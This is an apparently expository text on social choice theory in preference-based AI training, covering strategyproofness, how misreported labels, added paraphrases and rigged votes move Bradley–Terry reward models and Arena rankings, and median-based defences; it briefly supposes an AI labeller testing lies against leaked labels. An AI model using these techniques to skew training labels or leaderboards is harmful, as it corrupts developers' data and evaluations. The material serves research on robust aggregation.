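An optimist judges a shortlist by its best option, and a pessimist by its worst. The third possibility is the interesting one for labelling, since a developer could shortlist every reply that any labeller ranks first. This might work with three labellers, but with 10,000 the shortlist would exclude almost nothing. Conitzer and Walsh add that some shortlisting rules resist manipulation if voters compare sets of options in other ways. But a user gets only one reply. If a fixed tie-breaking procedure chooses it from the shortlist, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to the whole process, and if a lottery chooses it, Gibbard's theorem on chance applies instead.

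### Whether preference-based training meets the conditions

If a project only takes a majority vote on a single pair of replies, there are two possible outcomes, so a labeller who cares only about the result of the vote can't gain by marking the reply she likes less. But labellers who misreport usually care about the finished system, which chooses among countless replies, so training easily meets the theorems' condition of at least three possible outcomes.

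A labeller can gain by misreporting even with only two replies, if the policy mixes them. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, a labeller who prefers A and marks it 95 times in 100, instead of an honest 73, makes the chatbot give A more often. A majority vote on labellers' rankings would be strategyproof for two replies. The Bradley–Terry fit isn't strategyproof if honest labels are noisy, because it uses how often a labeller chooses a reply as a measure of how strongly she prefers it.

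Relaxing the condition of unrestricted preferences looks like a more promising way out, and it can work if labellers judge replies only by length. If every labeller wanted replies either as long or as short as possible, only two rankings would exist, and a majority vote between them would be strategyproof. If each labeller instead had an ideal length and disliked departures from it, a median rule would be strategyproof. Neither result holds once preferences are made much more realistic. Under the linear rewards that Kleine Buening and colleagues assume, two features are enough to allow every ranking of three replies, as long as the three don't lie on a straight line when plotted by those features. Reward models built on language models have thousands of internal features. The theorem applies even if nobody prefers gibberish to a sensible answer, because it requires only three replies that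 labellers could rank in any order.

Training produces a policy rather than a single reply, and people don't have arbitrary preferences over policies. Someone who prefers A to B on the job question will presumably prefer a policy that gives A there to an otherwise identical policy that gives B. The theorem doesn't apply directly to preferences with this much structure, but most of its conclusion still holds for a single contested prompt. A method that is strategyproof for all labellers must be strategyproof for those who care only about the job question. So if it picks one reply without using chance, then among these labellers either one person decides the reply or at most two replies can ever win. The method could still let Ana decide the job question and Ben the tax question. Nobody would then control the whole policy, and nobody would gain by lying, provided that no labeller's view about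 one prompt depends on what the chatbot does on the other.

Some labellers may care about the scores themselves, for instance because other developers will reuse the reward model. The possible outcomes then form a continuum, and a labeller might prefer scores closer to some ideal point. Zhou showed that only dictatorships are strategyproof if people's utilities fall off quadratically from their ideal points and the outcome can vary in two or more dimensions. The result depends on allowing people's views about one dimension to interact with their views about another. Border and Jordan found that taking a separate median in each dimension is strategyproof when there is no interaction, but that allowing even an infinitesimal amount leaves only dictatorships strategyproof. A labeller who wants cautious replies to be longer, because caution takes explaining, has preferences that interact.

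Noise doesn't protect a method from manipulation either. Labeller errors, random prompt sampling and randomness in training turn the process into a lottery over outcomes, so it falls under Gibbard's results on voting schemes that involve chance.

If labellers honestly report how strongly they feel, their reports can help the developer find good compromises like C, which Ana and Ben both valued at 0.9. But asking for intensities also gives each labeller one more thing to misreport. The theorem for game forms already covers these reports if the method doesn't use chance, because whether a labeller gains from a lie then depends only on which result she prefers.

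### What strategyproofness would cost

The classic theorems show that a strategyproof rule must be a bad one without showing how bad. Kleine Buening and colleagues put a number on it by turning a voting problem into a reward-learning problem:

1. Take one prompt with $m$ possible replies, and give each reply a feature of its own. A labeller's weight on a feature is then simply her utility for that reply.
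2. Convert each voter's ranking into utilities. Her favourite gets 1, her second choice gets $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is tiny, and the option in place $j$ gets $\delta(m-j)$ from third place down. The last option gets 0.
3. Run the training method on labellers with these utilities, and declare the reply it settles on the winner of the vote.

The result is a voting rule, which is strategyproof if the training method is. If the method also doesn't use chance, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that the rule is either a dictatorship or allows at most two replies to win.

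Suppose one of the $k$ labellers is the dictator. She ranks A first and B second, while everybody else ranks B first and A last. The method picks A. Social welfare here means the average of the labellers' utilities, so A yields $1/k$, whereas B would have yielded $(k-\delta)/k$, or almost 1. If instead only two replies can ever win, suppose that everybody has the same ranking and puts those two in third place or lower. Whichever wins is worth almost nothing, while the unanimous favourite would have been worth 1. (The preprint's proof asks for four labellers at this point, but what the argument needs is four replies.)

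Letting $\delta$ shrink towards zero, the worst-case shortfall in welfare is at least

$$W(\pi^*)-W(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\frac{k-1}{k}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the one that the method produces. As a ratio, the method reaches at most $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare. With ten labellers, the shortfall is 0.9 and the ratio is 10%.

The shortfall is in units of utility, on a scale where each labeller's favourite reply is worth 1 and her least favourite 0. If the favourite were worth 10, the shortfall in the same example would be 9. Multiplying every utility by a constant doesn't change the ratio, but adding a constant does. If we add 1 to every utility in the example with ten labellers and a dictator, each labeller's least favourite reply is worth 1 and her favourite 2. The method now achieves 1.1 out of a possible 2, or 55%, although nobody's preferences have changed and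 the shortfall is still 0.9. The claim that strategyproof methods do $k$ times worse therefore depends on giving each labeller's least favourite reply a utility of 0.

The preprint's proof has a gap for methods that use chance. It assumes Gibbard's theorem leaves only mixtures of dictatorships and duple rules, but the theorem allows unilateral rules of any kind. One of these draws a labeller at random and then flips a coin to pick between her two favourite replies. She can't gain by lying, because her two favourites are already in the coin flip if she answers honestly. In the proof's example, every labeller has a different favourite but the same second choice, so this rule picks the shared second choice half the time and achieves at least half of the optimal welfare.

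We can still prove the bound with an example that hides the compromise better. Suppose each labeller likes 100 replies almost equally, 99 that only she likes and one that everybody likes. One labeller's ballot doesn't reveal which of the 100 is the shared one. A rule that consults only one labeller will therefore find it 1% of the time on average over the possible arrangements, and the chance falls towards zero as the number of replies grows. A duple rule does no better if there are enough replies that could be the shared one. Random dictatorship always achieves at least $1/k$ when no utility is negative, so the bound can't be made tighter.

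According to the preprint's abstract, any strategyproof method must do $k$ times worse than the best policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues added "in the worst case" in the version published at NeurIPS 2025. This qualification matters a lot, because the worst case requires labellers who strongly favour replies that are worthless to everyone else, and a compromise that the method fails to choose. Suppose instead that half the labellers value only A, 30% only B and 20% only C. The best policy is to pick A, which gives an average welfare of 0.5. Random dictatorship, which follows a randomly drawn labeller, gives $0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2=0.38$, or 76% of that, however many labellers there are. If all labellers have the same favourite, random dictatorship matches the best policy.

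### How often manipulation is possible

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that a voter can gain by lying for some set of ballots, but it doesn't establish how common such sets are. Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan (2008), in *Elections can be manipulated often*, showed that with three options and any rule that treats the options alike and is far from a dictatorship, a random lie by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) drops the requirement that the options be treated alike, provided that the rule is also far from having only two possible winners.

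Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended the result to four or more options. If all rankings are equally likely, at least this share of all possible sets of ballots is manipulable:

$$10^{-4}\,\epsilon^{2}\,n^{-3}\,q^{-30}$$

Here $n$ is the number of voters, $q$ the number of options and $\epsilon$ the rule's distance from the nearest dictatorship. With ten voters, four options and $\epsilon=0.1$, the guaranteed share is about one in $10^{27}$. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) also covers rules that favour some options over others, but its guarantee for the same numbers is about one in $10^{221}$. These results matter to theorists because they rule out the share shrinking exponentially as voters or options are added, but guarantees this small are almost useless to a developer with ten labellers.

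Direct counting is more useful for small groups. Suppose three labellers rank three replies, every ranking is equally likely, the reply with the most first places wins, and ties go to the reply with the earlier letter. In one case out of six, at least one labeller can gain by lying. The share is about one in four with seven labellers and about one in twenty with 1,000. Real labellers' rankings agree more than random ones, so close contests are rarer on easy questions, but not on the contested questions where people have a motive to lie.

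All these figures describe rules that pick a winner, under which most lies change nothing. In a Bradley–Terry fit, a lie doesn't have to cross a threshold to change the result. Labellers can therefore usually gain by misreporting, as in the earlier example of three labellers averaging their scores, though the size of the gain varies.

### How hard a profitable lie is to find

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested in 1989 that a voting rule might be safe in practice if finding a lie that helps the voter takes too much computation. According to Conitzer and Walsh, the three asked whether a voter who knows all the other ballots can make a given option win. For many rules, a greedy procedure finds the answer quickly. The voter ranks that option first, then fills each lower place with any option that can go there without overtaking it. For other rules the problem is NP-hard, so no known method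 is fast on every instance. These rules include single transferable vote, the elimination system used in some national elections.

The Borda count ranks outputs as the Bradley–Terry fit does under idealised conditions. One voter can easily work out how to manipulate it, but the problem is NP-hard for two voters who coordinate. With a fixed number of options, though, even a coalition can find its best ballots in reasonable time, unless the voters have different weights.

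NP-hardness also concerns the worst instances, and typical ones may be easy. Walsh found that an algorithm for single transferable vote could often compute a manipulation quickly, even with hundreds of candidates. Isaksson and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their own theorem. If manipulable ballots are reasonably common and small random changes to a ballot often succeed, a voter can find a useful lie by trial and error, so computational hardness can't completely keep voters from finding manipulations.

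A contractor who labels pairs has an easier task than any of these voters. She only needs a lie that helps, not the best possible one. If she wants the chatbot to stop giving career advice, she can mark down career advice wherever it appears. But she doesn't know how everyone else labelled, whereas NP-hardness results usually assume that the manipulator knows every other ballot. Her ignorance probably protects developers more than computational complexity does, and that protection disappears if the labels leak. An AI labeller with access to them could fit its own reward model and test far more possible lies on it than a person would have the patience to try.

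### How much one labeller gains in a large group

One vote matters only when the others are nearly tied, so a voter in a large electorate can expect to gain very little by lying. Economists call a rule strategyproof in the large if, for any given pattern of random behaviour by the others, the expected gain from lying shrinks towards zero as the group grows. This argument works best for users who click a thumbs button. It is much weaker for contractors, because one contractor may supply thousands of labels, and Conitzer and Walsh point out that $k$ identical votes are equivalent to one vote with a weight of $k$.

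Suppose ten contractors supply equal shares of the labels on questions like the job question, and the other nine pick A 55% of the time. The tenth thinks A is more helpful but wants the chatbot to give B. If she always marks A honestly, A gets 59.5% of the labels. If she always marks B, A gets 49.5%. With a starting policy that gives A and B equally often and $\beta=5$, her lie cuts the chatbot's use of A from 87% to 48%. If 10,000 participants supplied equal shares, the same lie by one of them would cut it by about 0.04 percentage points.

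Together with the $1/k$ bound, this suggests that exact strategyproofness is the wrong requirement for a large pool. With 10,000 participants, a strategyproof method could in the worst case achieve only 0.01% of the possible welfare, all to remove a motive that was already tiny. The bound applies only to methods under which nobody can ever gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues also define a weaker standard, $\varepsilon$-strategyproofness, under which nobody can gain more than $\varepsilon$. Ordinary pooling may come close to this standard when each person's share of the labels is small and $\beta$ is moderate. With ten contractors, however, each can change the result substantially, and a method that removed the motive entirely could lose 90% of the welfare in the worst case.

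The developer could also settle for making honesty the best choice on average, given what labellers expect of each other, instead of the best choice against every possible set of labels. Conitzer and Walsh describe a relevant result called the revelation principle. Roughly, if a rule leads to good results when everyone behaves strategically, some other rule leads to the same results when everyone reports honestly. The second rule does the strategic reasoning for them. But to build it, the developer would have to know what labellers want and what they believe about each other, and contractors who have never met or seen a tally may hardly have such beliefs.

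Participants are also harder to count than labels. A developer that collects a million labels from one language model has only one participant, even if many copies of the model produced them, because a bias in the model's choices will push all the labels in the same direction. Adding independent people would reduce each person's influence, but adding copies of the model doesn't reduce the effect of its bias.

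## How misreported labels move a pooled reward model

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that under almost any voting rule somebody can sometimes gain by lying, but it doesn't identify which lie to tell. When a developer fits a single reward model to everyone's labels, the Borda count is a clue to which lies might work.

### Why the pooled fit follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples are the labeller's identity and the instruction she was following, if half the labellers were judging helpfulness and the other half harmlessness. Their main theorem identifies the ranking that a Bradley–Terry fit produces when labels from these different contexts are pooled.

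Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of labels that favour output $a$ over output $b$, with $p(a,a)$ set to one half. The Borda count of $a$, among $m$ outputs, is its average share:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{b}p(a,b)$$

An election official would give an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it, which leads to the same order. The theorem is that the fitted score of $a$ exceeds that of $b$ exactly when $\mathrm{BC}(a)>\mathrm{BC}(b)$. It rests on three assumptions:

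- The developer has unlimited labels, so it knows every $p(a,b)$ exactly.
- Labellers compare every pair equally often.
- Each output can have any score, independently of the others.

The proof is short. Each label pulls on the scores, and at the best fit the pulls on every output balance. For each output $a$, this means

$$\sum_{c}\sigma(r_a-r_c)=\sum_{c}p(a,c)$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$, and the right side is the actual number. The left side is the same increasing function of $r_a$ for every output, so an output with more wins must have a higher score. If an output loses every comparison, no finite score is low enough to give zero predicted wins, so Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove the theorem for fits with a small penalty on large scores.

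Halpern and colleagues trace the balancing equation to the mathematician Zermelo and note that Bradley, Terry and others later rediscovered it. They also show that the theorem still holds if the developer draws both outputs independently from some distribution, with each opponent counting in proportion to how often it comes up. After further training, the Borda count determines how much an output's probability grows relative to the others, so an output that was initially very rare can have the highest Borda count and still be rare.

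Real projects don't satisfy these assumptions, because labels are scarce and the outputs share parameters. Ge and colleagues prove that this sharing can overturn a unanimous preference. The Borda count therefore indicates how labels push the scores, but it can't predict the exact scores a large reward model will assign.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call labellers' incentive to misreport a key implication in their abstract, but they don't prove it. In the paper, they only note that participants in a Borda count may have such an incentive, which they treat as well known and support with an article by Michael Dummett. The argument is easy to complete for a labeller who cares only about which output scores highest. The fitted reward model and the Borda count rank outputs identically whatever the labels are, so any lie that changes the Borda winner also changes the top-scoring output. If she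 cares about how often the chatbot gives each reply, we have to work out how the lie changes the policy.

### Pulling down the competition

Take the job question again, with Ana, Ben and a third labeller, Cleo. Reply A recommends the move, B lays out the considerations, and C advises staying put. A fourth reply, D, misses the point and talks about the layout of the user's CV. Their honest rankings are:

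- Ana: A, B, C, D
- Ben: B, A, C, D
- Cleo: C, B, A, D

With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for first to fourth place, B beats A by 7 points to 6. Ana wants A to win. She already ranks A first, so she can only help it by taking points from its rivals. If she marks C and D as better than B, B drops to 5, but C rises to 6 and ties with A. She must therefore also mark D as better than C, which makes her reported ranking A, D, C, B.

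| Reply | Points if everyone is honest | Points after Ana's misreport |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 2 |

A wins 6 to 5. Ana has flipped three of her six comparisons, none of them involving A, so a developer who checked only her labels on A would find them all honest.

With unlimited labels, the fitted scores can be worked out exactly. If everyone is honest, B is 0.47 above A and C is 0.47 below A, while D's score falls without limit because nobody prefers it to any other option. After the misreport, B and C tie at 0.37 below A, and D is 1.14 below B and C.

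Whether Ana is better off depends on how hard the developer then optimises. Suppose she values the four replies at 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the chatbot used to give all four equally often. As before, $\beta$ is larger when training pushes harder towards high scores.

| $\beta$ | Use of A if Ana is honest | Use of A if she lies | Ana's average value if honest | Her average value if she lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
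| 1 | 31% | 38% | 2.12 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 2.15 | 2.21 |
| 5 | 9% | 76% | 2.08 | 2.64 |

At $\beta=1$, Ana's lie leaves her worse off. The chatbot gives A more often, but it also gives D, the reply that everyone likes least, 9% of the time. At $\beta=5$, it gives D less than 0.1% of the time, so Ana gets nearly all of the benefit of lying without the harm.

This helps explain a result that seems to contradict the example. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) find that anonymous pooling can become a random dictatorship, which is strategyproof. They assume that labellers always mark the option they prefer and that each labeller supplies the same share of the labels on every comparison. They also judge a model by its choices between two options, which it makes by picking each with its Bradley–Terry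 probability instead of always picking the one with the higher score.

Suppose the chatbot worked like that on the job question, so that it drew two of the four replies at random and chose between them with the fitted probabilities. By the balancing equation, it would give each reply in proportion to its Borda points. With honest labels, it would give A 6 times in 18, B 7 times, C 5 times and D never. Ana's misreport would leave A at 6 and move two of B's seven chances to D. She prefers B to D, so a false label gains her nothing and only hurts her when the chatbot reproduces the split in the labels. Once training favours the highest scorer, the same misreport helps A, because B falls to 5 points and A leads with 6.

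The assumption about noise also matters, because a labeller whose honest choices vary can still gain by always marking her favourite. Ordinary preference-based training often has both noisy labels and strong optimisation, so neither safeguard is reliable.

Ana's lie is also risky if other people can think of it. If Ben also lies and submits the ranking B, D, C, A, then B and C tie for first with 5 points each, and A and D get 4 each. Both Ana and Ben would have preferred the honest result, B, to a coin flip between B and C.

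Many prominent systems take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores, which would reduce the effect of Ana's misreport but not eliminate it. With honest labels, B beats every other reply. After Ana's misreport, A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, and each of the three also beats D. A, B and C then have two wins each, so the fit gives them equal scores.

A misreport of this type can even raise social welfare. Siththaranjan and colleagues use an example with three outputs, here called X, Y and Z, to show that the pooled fit doesn't maximise average utility. In it, 60% of labellers value X at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Y is valued at 3 by 90% of labellers, including all of X's supporters, and at 1 by the others. Everyone values Z at 2. X has the highest average utility, at 6 against 2.8 for Y, and beats both rivals by majority vote. Yet Y has the highest Borda count, 0.60 to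 X's 0.57, because nearly everybody prefers it to Z. If slightly more than a sixth of X's supporters falsely mark Z as better than Y, X gets the highest Borda count instead, and the average utility of the top-ranked output more than doubles. The lie helps here because X's supporters feel strongly, but people who cared much less about X could tell the same lie.

### Misreporting what matters in a reply

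Kleine Buening and colleagues model a misreport as labelling with false feature weights. They give small examples for two methods that other researchers designed for labellers who disagree. Both methods estimate each labeller's weights separately, so they use more information than an anonymous pool provides. The examples also assume unlimited data.

Pessimistic Social Welfare is a method by Zhong and colleagues for finding the policy with the highest total reward across labellers, using cautious estimates when data are limited. Suppose Ana cares only about how direct a reply is, with weights $(1,0)$, and Ben cares only about how well it covers the risks, with weights $(0,1)$. A balanced reply has features $(1/2,1/2)$, and a blunt one has $(3/4,0)$. Ana misreports her weights as $(1,-1)$, as though she disliked any mention of risk.

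| | Balanced reply | Blunt reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's true reward | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Ben's true reward | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 3/4 |
| Reward according to Ana's misreport | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total after her misreport | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The method switches from the balanced reply to the blunt one. Ana's reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while Ben's falls from 1/2 to 0. Her invented dislike of risk warnings exactly cancels his liking for them. She could also have caused the switch by exaggerating her love of directness to any weight above 2.

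Ana's misreporting would also work if the labels were pooled anonymously. When both labellers are honest, Ana picks the blunt reply 56 times in 100 and Ben picks it 38 times, so the balanced reply gets the higher score. When Ana labels according to her false weights, she picks the blunt reply 68 times in 100, which raises its share of the combined labels to 53% and gives it the higher score. Ana changes only 12 labels in 100, which would be hard to tell from ordinary variation in taste.

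MaxMin-RLHF instead aims to make the worst-off labeller as well off as possible. Suppose Ben now cares equally about directness and risk, with weights $(1/2,1/2)$. The balanced reply is worth 1/2 to each of them. The blunt one is worth 3/4 to Ana but only 3/8 to Ben, so the method chooses the balanced reply. If Ana again reports $(1,-1)$, the balanced reply appears to be worth nothing to her, so she looks like the worst-off labeller and the method chooses the blunt reply to help her. A rule that protects whoever is worst off therefore gives people a reason to appear worse off than they are. Exaggerating her love of directness would not have helped Ana here, because it would have made her look better off.

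Kleine Buening and colleagues' calculation assumes that the policy always gives the same reply. If the policy can mix the two replies, the best response to Ana's false report is to give the blunt reply four times in seven. Her true reward then falls from 0.75 to 0.64, which is still more than the 0.5 she gets by reporting honestly.

Their most dramatic example shows one labeller destroying nearly all the welfare under the method that maximises total reward. Here is a version with ten labellers:

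1. Nine labellers care only about accuracy, and each gives it a weight of 1/9. The tenth cares only about humour, with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about emoji.
2. One reply has 0.9999 units of accuracy and nothing else. Another has 0.01 units of humour, 0.99995 units of emoji and no accuracy.
3. With honest reports, the accurate reply has a total reward of 0.9999 and the emoji reply has 0.01. The method picks the accurate one, which is worth nothing to the tenth labeller.
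4. The tenth labeller reports that she cares only about emoji, with a weight of 1. The emoji reply now appears to have a total reward of 0.99995, slightly more than the accurate one, and the method picks it.

She gains 0.01, and total welfare falls by 99%. As the humour in the reply gets fainter, the loss approaches 100%.

This proof sums welfare over the labellers, although Kleine Buening and colleagues define social welfare as an average. Under their definition, welfare in the version above falls from about 0.1 to 0.001. With $k$ labellers, the largest loss the example can produce is therefore $1/k$ of the loss they state, and it shrinks as $k$ grows. The proportion lost is the same either way, so "nearly all" is still correct.

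The example also depends on how strong a preference the tenth labeller may report. The method lets her report a weight of 1, while each of the other nine has a true weight of 1/9, so her report counts as much as all of theirs combined. She has less influence in an anonymous pool, where she can supply only one label per comparison. Between the two replies, the nine pick the accurate one about 53% of the time. If the tenth labels according to her false weights, she picks the emoji reply 73% of the time, and the accurate reply still gets 50.2% of the labels. Raising her 73% to about 75% would be enough to make the emoji reply win. If the nine cared enough to pick the accurate reply 73% of the time, it would get at least 66% of the labels whatever she did. One labeller can change which reply wins in a pool only when the others are nearly indifferent, or when she supplies far more than her share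 of the labels.

### Adding outputs instead of changing labels

A reply's Borda count depends on which other replies are available for comparison, so someone who can add replies may be able to change the ranking without giving any false labels. In elections, this is called strategic nomination.

In Ana, Ben and Cleo's honest rankings, B beats A by 7 points to 6. Adding two paraphrases of A reverses the result, even though nobody's opinion of A or B changes. Both paraphrases are slightly clumsier than A, so all three labellers rank them directly below it. A gains two points from each labeller and finishes with 12. B gains two points each from Ben and Cleo, who rank it above A and its paraphrases, but nothing from Ana, so it finishes with 11.

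Near-duplicates like these arise naturally in preference data. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model tends to produce a few substantive answers in many wordings. The number of versions of each answer then reflects how the developer sampled and filtered the replies at least as much as what people prefer. Paraphrases are harder to merge than exact copies. A developer could therefore tilt the reward towards a particular answer by accident, and anyone who can influence which replies go to the labellers could do it on purpose.

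Submitting copies of a model can also help a company through luck. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, study public leaderboards, where companies submit models and visitors vote on pairs of answers. Suppose ten companies each submit one equally good model. Chance decides which comes first, so each company has a 10% chance. If one company submits ten copies of its model, it has ten of the 19 entries and a 53% chance. Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and enough votes per pair, a company with a competitive model gains by submitting another copy.

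### Simulated manipulation of a public leaderboard

Researchers have also run their largest tests of misreporting on leaderboards. Arena, the voting website, ranks models with a Bradley–Terry fit, so the Borda theorem suggests that its rankings should have the same weaknesses. Early studies of vote manipulation on Arena focused on comparisons that included the model the manipulator wanted to promote. This method is slow because the site has more than 190 models, and any particular one appears in only about 1% of new comparisons.

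*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that votes on comparisons between other models can also improve a model's rank, just as Ana could help A with labels on B, C and D. In simulations on about 1.7 million past votes, hundreds of new votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, took the Borda theorem as their starting point and simulated three kinds of manipulation on a public set of over 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models:

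- Strategic voting adds votes that help a chosen model, including false votes on pairs of its competitors.
- Strategic nomination adds copies of other models that the chosen model beats more reliably than its rivals do.
- Strategic prompting adds honest votes, but on types of prompt where the chosen model does especially well, such as prompts in a particular language.

They limited the added votes or prompts to 10,000, about 10% of the total, and the added models to ten copies.

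| Manipulation | Largest gain in rank | How widely it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Voting, with the ranking recalculated for every vote | 20 places | 23 models rose by more than ten places |
| Voting, by a simple fixed rule | 15 places | 21 models rose by more than ten places |
| Nomination | 15 places | Gains of one to seven places were typical |
| Prompting | 15 places | 500 prompts were enough to move some models |
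| Nomination and prompting together | 45 places | Nine models rose by more than ten places |

The gain of 45 places is an extreme case, and it involves no false votes. Moving a model up two or three places through strategic voting usually took less than 2% of the votes, or under 2,000. Models just below a cluster of close competitors were the easiest to move, since a small change in score took them past several at once.

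When Fleisig and colleagues varied the size of the dataset, the number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to it. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so a manipulator who needed 2% of that number would have to cast about 100,000. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier study by Min and colleagues, which needed only hundreds of votes in a dataset of 1.7 million. One possible reason is that Min and colleagues exploited Elo ratings, which usually give recent results more weight, while a Bradley–Terry fit counts old and new votes equally. Another is that gaining a single place can take very few votes where the scores are close together.

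The results for strategic prompting probably overstate what a manipulator could achieve. For each model, Fleisig and colleagues found the language in which it ranked highest, then added copies of existing comparisons in that language. A language needed only 20 comparisons to qualify, so a model could rank highest in one by luck, and those lucky results would then be copied thousands of times. A real manipulator would have to collect new votes, and the model would probably do less well in those. Consistent with this, models tended to gain more when their best language had fewer comparisons. Luck is unlikely to explain all of the gains, though. Models still rose by up to 14 places when the team grouped prompts by whether they called for things like creativity or mathematics, and those groups should be larger.

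All of these results come from simulations. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues didn't try to move any model on the live site. Their main results also assume that a strategic voter knows which models she is comparing, which the site tries to prevent.

The Arena experiments ranked models and did not train a reward model. A leaderboard fits one score for each of 55 models, many of which have thousands of votes, whereas a reward model has to score outputs that nobody has compared, so the numbers of places gained and votes needed don't transfer. The experiments also found that, under a Bradley–Terry fit to real human votes, false labels on pairs that don't include a favoured model can raise its ranking, and this finding does transfer. One manipulator is more likely to control 10% of the votes in a labelling project than on a public website, since each of ten contractors with equal workloads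 supplies that share. Because Arena sells comparisons to companies, manipulated votes could also end up in training data.

Some of the defences Fleisig and colleagues propose would change how the site is run. The site could require voters to log in, look for people whose votes always help the same model, stop visitors from viewing many comparisons without voting, and refuse large batches of similar models. To counter strategic prompting, it could group similar prompts and give each group equal weight. These measures wouldn't catch someone who misreports on only a few comparisons, or a large group that divides the work.

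The main change to the scoring borrows from a variant of the Borda count used in Nauru, which gives a voter's first choice one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. Moving a rival from second place to last then lowers its score by less than half a point, however many options there are. Political scientists have documented effective strategic voting and nomination in Kiribati, which has used the ordinary Borda count for some elections. The same tactics seem to have been far less effective in Nauru.

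A developer can't apply Nauru's rule directly to pooled labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points by place on each ballot, only the Borda count can be computed from the pooled shares. Suppose one labeller ranks three replies B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if the rankings were A, B, C and C, B, A. But A has no first places in the first case and one in the second, and the developer can't tell from the pooled labels which case is real.

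Fleisig and colleagues therefore use the models' overall ranking in place of individual ballots, so that wins by highly ranked models count for more. A blend of 75% this weighting and 25% ordinary weighting reduced the largest gain from strategic nomination from 15 places to 8, but slightly raised the average gain, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The new weighting alone reduced the largest gain to 12 places and raised the average to 4.39.

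## Aggregation rules that limit the gain from misreporting

Reweighting the wins on a leaderboard reduced the largest gains from manipulation but not the average gain. Other rules can eliminate the gain if labellers' preferences have a simple enough structure.

### The median of a single score

Under averaging, the best report for the labeller who wanted a reply's mean score to be 6 could be anything from 0 to 10, depending on the other two scores. Suppose the developer instead takes the median, the middle of the three scores. If the others give 4 and 9, her honest 6 is the result. If they give 7 and 9, the result is 7 whether she reports 6 or 0, and a report above 7 moves it further from 6. The median depends on which side of the middle her report falls, so exaggerating in the direction she favours doesn't change the result.

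This holds for any labeller with single-peaked preferences, meaning she has an ideal score and likes a result less the further it is from that score on either side. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits the result to Duncan Black, who published it in 1948. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) looked for every strategyproof rule that asks only for an ideal score, treats people alike and never picks a score when everyone would prefer another. Each of these rules adds fixed ballots to the real ones, one fewer than the number of participants, and takes the median of them all. With three labellers and fixed ballots of 0 and 10, the result is the ordinary median. With two fixed ballots of 10, it is the highest score given, which might suit a harm rating. With two fixed ballots of 5, it is 5 unless all three labellers are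 on the same side of 5.

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) states the median's guarantee against misreporting for an odd number of voters. With an even number, the usual convention of averaging the two middle scores breaks the guarantee. If four labellers want scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 and report them truthfully, the result is 5, but the labeller who wants 6 can get it by reporting 8. Always taking the lower of the two middle scores restores the guarantee.

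The guarantee also depends on what labellers want. In the harm example, labellers had a reason to misreport under the rule that one report of harm is enough, which is equivalent to taking the highest score. They had no fixed ideal, because what they wanted recorded depended on what the others had seen. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), Hao and Duan model labellers who gain when the system adopts their own report. The median doesn't ensure truthful reporting in that model, because a labeller whose honest report would never be the median can sometimes get their report adopted by changing it. In equilibrium, everyone reports the same arbitrary number.

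### A separate median for each feature

Labellers usually care about more than one feature of a reply. A developer can estimate how much weight each labeller puts on each feature, then take the median weight for each feature. The result is called the coordinate-wise median. *Mechanism Design for Connecting Regions Under Disruptions* (2026) cites a theorem that, for single-peaked preferences in several dimensions, such medians are the only strategyproof rules that treat everyone alike, provided that fixed ballots can be added to the real ones.

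Taking the median of each coordinate separately can produce a result that nobody wants. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) gives the example of three voters at (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), whose coordinate-wise median is (0,0,0). The result can be worse in reward modelling. Suppose three labellers each give a weight of 1 to a different feature and −0.1 to the other two. The median weight for every feature is −0.1, so the developer trains the policy to minimise all three features. If each feature can range from −1 to 1, every labeller gets −0.8, whereas a policy that maximised all three features would have given each of them 0.8.

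The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. It always stays among the reports, but it is easier to manipulate.

Coordinate-wise medians are no longer strategyproof when more of one feature means less of another, because labellers care about the policy trained on the medians rather than the medians themselves. Suppose a chatbot can either be direct or cover the risks, but can't do both. Ana's weights on directness and covering risks are (0.6, 0.5), Ben's are (0.2, 0.9) and Cleo's are (0.4, 0.1). The medians are 0.4 and 0.5, so the chatbot covers the risks. If Ana claims to give no weight to risks, the median weight on risks drops to 0.1 and the chatbot becomes direct, as she prefers.

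### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

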